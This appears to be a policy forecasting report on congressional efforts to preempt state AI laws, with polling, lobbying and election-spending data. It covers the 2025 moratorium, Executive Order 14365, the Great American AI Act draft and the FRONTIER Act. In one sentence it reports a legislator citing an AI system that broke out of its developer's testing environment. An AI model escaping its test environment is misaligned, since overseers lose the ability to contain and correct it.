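The base rate of about 5% a year comes mostly from subjects that Congress could ignore for years at a time, but it has not ignored AI. Since May 2025, Republican leaders have tried to put a ban on state AI laws into two major bills, President Trump has told his administration to challenge those laws in court, and two House members, one from each party, have worked through successive versions of a compromise. None of this has produced a statute, but the proposals have moved from a ten-year ban on state laws, without any federal rules, to a set of federal rules that omits the ban.

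### The ten-year moratorium

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans were writing a large budget bill to cut taxes and spending. The Energy and Commerce Committee's part would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that apply to AI in the same way as to anything else. The committee approved this part on 14 May by 29 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed.

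The House passed the whole bill eight days later, 215–214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then said that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it, a change that would have defeated the bill.

Republicans put the ban on state AI laws in the budget bill because reconciliation bills can't be filibustered. But reconciliation excludes provisions that, like the ban, have little to do with federal money. Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants, so that states that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. His early text appeared to put a $42 billion program at stake, but later drafts covered only $500 million in new funds, which California could easily refuse.

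Many Republicans disliked even that. Seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop it because they wanted to keep their power to protect residents. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version. It exempted laws on child safety and on people's likenesses if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She abandoned the deal a day later. She said technology companies could still use it to exploit children, performers and conservatives, and that Congress should pass its own protections before it blocked state laws.

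Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. The moratorium's sponsors needed only 50 votes plus the vice president's, and their failure to get them in a Senate with 53 Republicans is more informative. Outside reconciliation they would need 60 votes.

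### The 2025 defense bill

Republicans tried again that autumn, and by mid-November they were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put it in the annual defense authorization act, and Trump publicly urged Congress to do so. State attorneys general from both parties objected, as did several prominent Republicans. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense act was the wrong place for it, and Congress passed the act without AI preemption.

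This failure is better evidence than the 99–1 vote. The president wanted the provision, his party controlled both chambers, and the bill carrying it was certain to pass. But a defense bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and Republicans had no finished set of federal AI rules to offer in exchange. Negotiators cut the provision, as they had cut Steve King's language from the farm bill, and both bills then became law.

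### Executive Order 14365 and the courts

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, within days of that defeat. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband program money left over after networks are built. California was the most exposed because it had passed more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

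The order has not stopped states from legislating. New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws after it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning.

Colorado is the only state where federal pressure may have worked. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the state's 2024 AI Act in court, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced the act before any judge had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The court challenges probably sped up the replacement, but they weren't the only cause, because Governor Polis had been asking for changes since he signed the original act in 2024.

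The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws. The order's theory relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the commission enforces. Under this theory, if a state law against discriminatory results forces a developer to alter a model's accurate answers, the developer is giving customers false information, which federal law forbids. The developer can't obey both laws, so federal law overrides the state law.

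In July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under it, a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The theory has several weaknesses. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, and courts can disagree. Colorado had replaced the act seven weeks earlier. And the theory barely applies to the laws on frontier developers, which don't make a model give different answers.

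At the end of November, it was unclear whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce any court ruling before Congress acts. The closest thing to a court victory for preemption was unrelated to the order. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law that required large online platforms to block deceptive AI-made election content, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Older federal statutes can therefore override some state AI laws, but no comparable statute covers the safety duties of frontier developers, so AI companies that want relief from those duties still need Congress to act.

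### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It recommended that states not be allowed to regulate AI development, and that they not unduly burden people who use AI for lawful purposes. States would keep their general consumer and child protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

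A statute that followed the framework closely would probably be a sweeping bar, because it would cover laws on AI's use as well as its development. Its scope would depend on what "unduly burden" meant, and the framework only listed recommendations, with no statutory text to settle that.

Blackburn, who had led the fight against the 2025 moratorium, was by then writing a preemption bill of her own. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from December 2025, describes regular risk assessments and a duty of care that would require AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. The text her office released in March has 17 titles, on subjects from chatbots to federal agencies' use of AI, with a preemption section near the end. That section would displace state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and most state laws on digital replicas of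 people.

Blackburn's bill is so broad that it is unlikely to pass, but it matters mainly because it helps explain the 99–1 vote. She had objected to removing state protections without replacing them, and she was willing to override state law once she could write the federal protections herself. Another Senate draft makes a similar trade, overriding state law while letting the federal government block unsafe models.

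### The June 2026 draft

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had been working on preemption in the House, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, with two more members from each party. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, the pair argued that only a law written by both parties would survive changes in Congress and the White House. They credited California, New York and Illinois with serious work, but said that AI's risks cross state lines.

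The draft covers workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards as well as safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Only a few sections deal with the bargain over state law.

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would bar states from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would not affect general laws, common-law rights to sue, or any rule about what happens "upon or after" a model's deployment, including how companies offer and use it. The section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

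In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as they already must in California. They would also have to hire a federally licensed outside organization to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions are good enough. The audits would start within a year and be repeated every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could sue to collect. A separate section would protect whistleblowers throughout the AI industry. An employee fired for reporting a violation could get the job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive that right.

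The frameworks and audits would expire on the same day as the freeze, so neither side could keep the half of the bargain it liked and let the rest lapse. As with credit reporting, supporters of regulation could demand more in exchange for a renewal. Only the whistleblower protections would be permanent. If Congress let everything else expire, SB 53 would presumably become enforceable again, since the draft suspends state laws without repealing them.

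People immediately disagreed about what the draft would displace. Roll Call reported that, according to Trahan's office, it would preempt AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI content. The office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in the three states, but the bill doesn't distinguish between federalizing laws and preempting them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws. Section 121 makes that doubtful, at least for the duties that apply while a company is developing a model. The section does leave laws on AI's use in place, so the draft still counts as a narrow ceiling.

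Safety groups opposed it anyway. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current state floor into a federal ceiling. LawAI judged the preemption so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Her complaint is hard to reconcile with the text, which keeps laws on deployed AI products and creates an audit system that no state except Illinois has. Carson's objection is harder to answer, because a state that discovered a new danger in how companies train models could not have acted on it for three years.

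### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan responded to the criticism within two months by introducing the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The bill took the safety provisions out of the larger draft and rewrote them. It has three sponsors from each party. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a developer's duties would depend on how much it earned and how much it spent on AI over the previous three years. Each tier also has the duties of those above it in this table.

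| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model that uses more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
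| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organization |

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules and license assessors, who would decide whether a company's precautions are sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard leaves the assessors a lot of discretion, because there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk. Fines would again reach $1 million per violation per day.

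The bill's biggest new power would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order restricting a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. An assessor who saw such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

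Developers would benefit too, because they could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and no federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. LawAI had complained that the government used improvised and legally doubtful authority against one company's models that June, without due process. A developer worried about a repeat might value a limit on federal power more than relief from three similar state laws, which gives Congress something besides preemption to offer in a deal.

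Section 9 is much narrower than the June freeze. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It would leave in place state laws on training data, general laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases.

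The word "new" could be read two ways. In its ordinary sense, a ban on new obligations would leave SB 53 alone, since that law has been in force since January 2026. But the sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets in their summary. A judge would have to choose between these readings, and Illinois's audit duty, which is already law but doesn't start until 2028, would be even harder to classify. The bill counts as a narrow ceiling in this forecast under either reading, because the other 47 states would lose the power to regulate those subjects.

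The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's but would apparently last longer, since the summary of its nine sections includes no sunset. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules, but the summary doesn't tie preemption to their completion. States could therefore lose their powers before the federal system is working, as happened with genetically modified food.

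Reactions were warmer this time. In a statement that Capitol Releases published, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its "narrower preemption". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preempting states at all and to the loss of the whistleblower section. The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* also found that omission odd. The bill would set up a confidential channel for any employee to report an incident, but would do nothing for an employee fired for using it.

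The sponsors supported the bill for different reasons, which may be why six of them could agree on it. According to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Trahan's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it covered only a handful of companies and spared startups. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said Congress needed a bill that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law".

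This Congress is very unlikely to pass the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and it lists no later action.

### Trahan's proposal for a floor

On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won the midterms, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. The bill text was still to follow, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The summary calls for "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but keep those that protect people more.

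A federal floor removes most of the bill's benefit to industry. In July Trahan had promised developers "a single, clear national standard", but under a floor they would have to meet the federal rules plus those of every state that went further. Breach notification bills failed partly over whether to let states exceed federal requirements.

It would also need a way to decide which law is more protective. If a state requires audits twice a year but sets its maximum fine at a tenth of the federal one, someone has to judge whether the state law is stronger as a whole or compare the two laws provision by provision. Federal medical privacy rules already rely on this kind of comparison, so it can be done, but it gives companies less certainty than a ceiling.

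Trahan may have changed her mind, but it seems more likely that she is asking for more than she expects to get before a negotiation in which her party will have more power. She backed a ceiling twice in 2026, when safety groups were already attacking her for it, and she knows that any bill needs Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. But returning to a ceiling would now be awkward, because she would have to explain to the same groups why she had given up what she had just offered them.

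### What each proposal would do to SB 53

| Proposal | Effect on California's SB 53 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable until 2035, with no federal duties | Sweeping bar |
| Senate grant condition, June 2025 | Enforceable if California gave up the money | Does not count |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Enforceable unless a court rules otherwise | Does not count |
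| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Development duties suspended for three years; similar federal duties and audits | Narrow ceiling |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports displaced, on the sponsors' reading; whistleblower protection stays | Narrow ceiling |
| Trahan's summary, November 2026 | Stays wherever it is more protective | Floor-only |

Some entries simplify a dispute. For instance, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before releasing or modifying a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Under the June draft, California could argue that this duty concerns deployment, which the draft leaves to the states. A developer could answer that it must prepare the report while the model is in development.

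A company's duties would also depend on which proposal passed. For example, a developer that has trained a frontier model, has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years must publish and follow a safety framework under SB 53. The June draft would also require this and would add audits. The FRONTIER Act would not require the developer to write a framework, because its spending is below the $1 billion threshold for the large tier, and California could no longer require one either. Under Trahan's floor, California's requirement would presumably survive.

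By contrast, a startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending earns too little for California's heavier duties to apply, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to have both a framework and a yearly audit. The FRONTIER Act is therefore stricter than SB 53 for some developers and looser for others. California's members of Congress could truthfully describe it as a gain or a loss, depending on which companies they meant.

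### The midterms and the lame-duck session

Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main campaign issue. They expect the state patchwork to survive the election but think it could lead to a federal standard. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote, seemingly because investors expected tougher rules.

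The old Congress can act until 3 January. Republicans have a strong reason to hurry, since they are about to lose control of the committees and the floor schedule. But they still lack 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats have as much reason to wait for January on AI as on college sports.

The annual defense act is the obvious vehicle for preemption, and negotiators were still working on it in early December. A sweeping bar on state AI laws would have to overcome the resistance that kept it out of last year's act, and Democrats now have more to gain by waiting. A narrow ceiling would need an agreed text. Only one text is bipartisan, and its Democratic author stopped supporting a ceiling in November. The farm and highway bills look no better, since both have had their own preemption disputes.

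Expectations were low even before the election. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The same month, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) likewise found a broader willingness to regulate AI development but no quick way to pass a law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's preview of the preemption debate treated the Democratic House in January as the next stage.

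### What the next Congress and the president might accept

Senate Democrats were already debating in November how to put guardrails on AI quickly, and one senator proposed a special committee for the purpose, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). A single committee could prevent the kind of fight over jurisdiction that helped kill the breach notification bills. But if the existing committees refused to give up their authority, it could become one more committee claiming jurisdiction over AI.

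The two people most likely to lead the existing committees have mixed records on preemption. Frank Pallone, of House Energy and Commerce, voted against the 2025 moratorium, but in 2022 he defended barring states from going beyond federal privacy rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, worked with Blackburn to remove the moratorium, but she also wrote a preemptive privacy bill in 2024 and a preemptive college sports bill this year. Both seem willing to override state law in exchange for concessions, but neither has accepted a moratorium without them.

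The president's terms for signing a bill are harder to judge. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that legislation will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants a light touch. He considers this a chance for modest rules that address the main concerns without slowing innovation. Just before the June draft came out, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's audits, by contrast, are mandatory, and its under secretary looks a lot like the new rulemaking body that the White House framework asked Congress not to create.

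The White House and Democrats still have some room for a deal that preempts a narrow set of state laws and imposes binding federal safety duties. The White House wants states to stop regulating AI development, and section 9 of the July bill would preempt the state frontier laws that companies care about most. Democrats want the binding duties, which they can hardly enact without Trump's signature.

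Doing nothing hurts Democrats less than Republicans. If talks fail, the state laws stay, and two of the three frontier laws grow stricter as more of their duties start in 2027 and 2028. Democrats can therefore refuse a weak deal unless they come to think the state laws are too weak for the danger. Republicans gain nothing from delay except the hope of a better Congress after 2028, so they have more reason to compromise, provided AI companies think a single national rule is worth the concessions.

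## Public opinion, lobbying and election spending

A deal to preempt state AI laws needs companies that will accept federal obligations and opponents of preemption who will give up some state laws. Polls, lobbying positions and campaign spending offer evidence of how many there are of each.

### A national standard or a ban

Two polls a few days apart in November 2025 gave nearly opposite results. Morning Consult, polling for the technology trade group TechNet, asked registered voters to choose between "a single national development policy" on AI and "50 individual states mandating their own", and 71% chose the national policy (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025). Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against preemption, asked likely voters whether states should be free to make their own AI laws, and 52% said yes while 35% said no (*National AI Toplines*, 2025).

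Opinion can't have changed that much in a few days, so the wording probably explains most of the gap. TechNet's question had no "don't know" option, and the only alternative to a national policy was fifty separate ones. Some people who chose the national policy may not have wanted to bar all state action. In the same poll, 70% agreed that national standards could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Morning Consult repeated the main question after presenting arguments, nearly all for a national policy, and support rose only to 75%. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) had found a similar rise in June 2025, from 71% to 76%.

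The most neutral question comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of adults wanted the federal government to "take the lead" on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. This doesn't show majority support for preemption, because the federal government can lead by setting minimum standards that states may exceed. Opinion looks even less settled when people have more options. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that Fox News found voters split between oversight by the technology industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%).

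Preemption is least popular when pollsters describe it as blocking the states. In a YouGov survey reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, opponents of adding such a provision to a military spending bill outnumbered supporters three to one. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports an Echelon Insights survey, conducted for a children's advocacy group, in which 59% opposed the ten-year moratorium and 73% favored regulation by both state and federal governments.

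Republicans' answers depend most on how the question is worded. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found that Trump voters preferred federal to state regulation by a wider margin than Harris voters did, but in the YouGov poll Trump voters opposed blocking state regulation.

| Poll | Sample | Question | All | By party or 2024 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center (SSRS), February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Who should take the lead? | Federal 52%, states 15% | Democrats 57–15, independents 45–17, Republicans 47–15 |
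| POLITICO, May 2026 | 2024 voters | Who should set the rules? | – | Federal over states: Trump voters 59–24, Harris voters 51–27 |
| TechNet (Morning Consult), November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | One national policy or 50 state ones? | National 71%, states 29% | Little difference in the June poll |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | May states make their own AI laws? | Yes 52%, no 35% | Democrats 57–30, independents 54–34, Republicans 47–41 |
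| Demand Progress, same poll | 1,529 of them | A federal floor or a ceiling? | Floor 53%, ceiling 34% | Democrats 61–24, independents 60–30, Republicans 38–46 |
| Institute for Family Studies (YouGov), November 2025 | Voters | Block states through a military bill? | Oppose 57%, support 19% | Opposed: Harris voters 70–14, Trump voters 43–25 |
| Common Sense Media (Echelon Insights), May 2025 | 1,022 voters | Ban state AI rules for ten years? | Oppose 59% | Republicans opposed, 50–31 |

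In the Demand Progress poll, Republicans leaned toward letting states legislate, but when asked to choose between a federal floor and a federal ceiling, they preferred the ceiling. Democrats also favor federal leadership by a wide margin, but mostly in the form of a floor.

A ceiling with federal duties is the version most likely to pass, but it has had little polling. Demand Progress asked whether blocking state rules would make sense alongside a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies. Only 31% thought so, and 56% still wanted states to be able to add their own rules. This is weak evidence that adding duties does not increase support for preemption, because respondents had just answered three questions about a Republican plan to put a ban on state AI rules in the defense bill, and because transparency is a much lighter duty than the audits and emergency orders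 in the FRONTIER Act.

Another poll, reported in Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), found that 56% of likely voters in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed efforts to weaken state laws on catastrophic risk. The poll's wording almost guaranteed opposition, and the two sponsors would dispute that their draft weakened those laws.

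Voters of both parties want more AI regulation from some level of government. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more, including 61% of Republicans, and 12% wanted less. But the strongest recent shift in opinion concerns data centers. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share of adults in the Annenberg survey who opposed new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%. Anger about data centers helped Democrats in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Legislators can learn little from that anger about how voters would react to a federal ceiling on safety rules.

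### What companies and investors want

Large AI companies and their trade groups asked the White House for preemption in 2025 and then lobbied for the ten-year moratorium, writes Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The main developers have not all taken the same position:

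- OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to relieve developers of state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a leading donor to the campaign for a single national rulebook.
- Google asked at about the same time for preemption of state laws on frontier models, and its lobbyists later supported the moratorium.
- Meta and Microsoft also had lobbyists pressing the Senate to keep the moratorium.
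- Anthropic opposed the moratorium and endorsed California's SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws.
- xAI has fought state regulation in court, including Colorado's 2024 act.

Among investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has put the most money behind preemption. Some smaller AI companies also want it because complying with different state laws is costly. Alvarez accepts that this concern has some basis but thinks large companies would gain at least as much. A narrow federal ceiling would help smaller firms little, since state frontier laws already exempt them from the heaviest duties. The laws that burden them mostly regulate how businesses use AI, and only a broad bar on state AI laws would remove those.

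Some conservative groups want Congress to preempt state AI laws before it writes federal rules. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition asks Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) attacks the bipartisan June draft for taking this approach, complaining that Congress promises safeguards "eventually". The complaint applies more to the coalition's plan than to the draft, which would have started outside audits within a year.

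### What officials and advocacy groups want

State officials of both parties have mostly defended their power to legislate. Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors did so that summer. POLITICO reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes preemption and tried to pass an AI "bill of rights". In Utah, the White House opposed a Republican legislator's AI safety bill, and the legislator called the interference disappointing.

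MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) finds that the federal threat to broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. Nationwide, though, legislators of both parties kept introducing such bills.

Members of Congress are more open to a deal than state officials are. Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) reprints a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that moderate Democrats and members from California were interested in a federal AI law that preempts the states. They ruled out a blanket pause on state laws unless a federal standard came first, and several conservative Republicans agreed. But the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which represents the House's progressive Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption in that year's defense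 bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, avoided taking a side at the time, saying the issue had not reached the party's leaders, according to Demand Progress.

Many advocacy groups have organized against preemption. Common Sense Media led 77 organizations against the 2025 moratorium, and Demand Progress led more than 250 against putting a ban in the defense bill. In May 2026, more than 40 child-safety, labor, environmental and watchdog groups urged Trahan to reject any deal that included state AI laws. Unions also have other goals, and some of their members build data centers. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, said in October that "data centers will be built" (Stanciuc 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*).

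The table separates support for banning state AI laws without replacing them from support for setting federal requirements that states may not exceed. Each entry simplifies the group's position, since few of these groups are unanimous.

| Group | Bar on state laws, no federal duties | Ceiling with federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| White House and House Republican leaders | Supported in 2025 | Open to light duties |
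| OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Most lobbied for it in 2025 | Want one national rule; acceptable duties unclear |
| Anthropic | Opposed | Open if the duties are real |
| Moderate and California Democrats | Opposed | Many interested |
| Progressive Democrats | Opposed | Opposed in the 2025 defense bill |
| Republican governors who wrote to the Senate | Opposed | No shared position |
| Child-safety and labor coalitions | Opposed | Mostly opposed |
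| AI-safety groups | Opposed | Divided |

### Spending in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates. Most of the $79 million came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

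Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among the biggest donors. An affiliated group, Build American AI, planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising for uniform federal rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

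Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the group $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money is spent on elections.

The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. According to Sledge's analysis of federal filings, $21.3 million of that was spent on one race, a congressional primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost that race to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated an author of a state AI law but did not elect an opponent of such laws.

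After that primary, the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives results for several races that AI groups entered.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
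| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
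| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

Some of these totals vary by source. White gives nearly $4.1 million for South Carolina, for example, and the two New York entries add up to slightly more than Sledge's total. White also counts nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, but that figure includes cryptocurrency groups, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

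### What a win rate can show

Leading the Future can still report many victories, because it spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy that cryptocurrency groups used before. In 2024, 82% of the candidates one such group endorsed already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

Suppose a super PAC backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 40.5 wins out of 45, a win rate of 90%, even if its advertisements change no votes. If it lost all five close races, its expected win rate would still be about 84%. A fair test of the spending's effect would compare each result with the candidate's odds before the super PAC spent anything.

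Losses are hard to interpret too. Most of the losers in the table were Republicans in a strongly Democratic year, and might have lost by as much without AI money. The results therefore don't show that support from AI companies hurts a candidate, though Graham's opponent clearly thought it could when she called Graham "Data Center Darline".

Money for safe candidates can still buy influence, since a member who was always going to win may remember who helped. Win rates don't measure that influence, or show whether the $8.1 million spent against Bores made other legislators more cautious about regulating AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

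### Whether industry is united and a deal exists

Most AI companies want a national rule, but they disagree about what it should require. The AI industry therefore at best partly meets the earlier test of a united industry. Food companies and carmakers also had their differences, but they did not fund rival campaigns against each other's candidates.

Congress could still pass a narrow ceiling despite the split, because a bill like the FRONTIER Act would give Leading the Future some preemption and Public First mandatory safety duties. But nothing in the lobbying record shows that Leading the Future's donors would accept those duties, and Alvarez notes that technology companies often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them preemption. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued in August that the preemption fight was keeping Congress from agreeing on any federal AI framework.

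Enough opponents in Congress would probably accept a narrow ceiling with strong duties. Moderate and California Democrats have expressed interest, and Marsha Blackburn has written her own preemption bill. Many of the advocacy groups would not accept one, and they can make a deal politically risky for Democrats. In the Demand Progress poll, half of Democratic voters said they would be more likely to back a primary challenger to a member who supported a ban on state AI laws. But the pollster described the ban as a proposal from Trump and Republicans, and a bill written by Democrats that included audits should be easier to defend.

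No similar group of opponents seems ready to accept a broad ban on state AI laws, and the companies asking for the broadest preemption have offered the least in return. The clearest sign of progress toward a narrow federal ceiling on state rules would be OpenAI or Leading the Future publicly endorsing mandatory outside audits.

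## Prediction markets and expert forecasts

Forecasters have been estimating the probability of federal AI legislation since at least 2024. Some trade on prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 trades at 20 cents, traders put the chance at about 20%. Others submit probabilities to a forecasting platform, which combines them. Most questions on these markets and platforms are about AI regulation in general, and the few about preemption have attracted hardly any traders.

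### The closest match

The closest match to this forecast is the play-money market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* on Manifold. Its deadline is the first of this forecast's three dates. On 24 November 2025, while Republicans were trying to put preemption in the defense bill, the market's probability was 38%, with six traders. By 24 March 2026, after that attempt had failed, the probability was 24%, with 13 traders.

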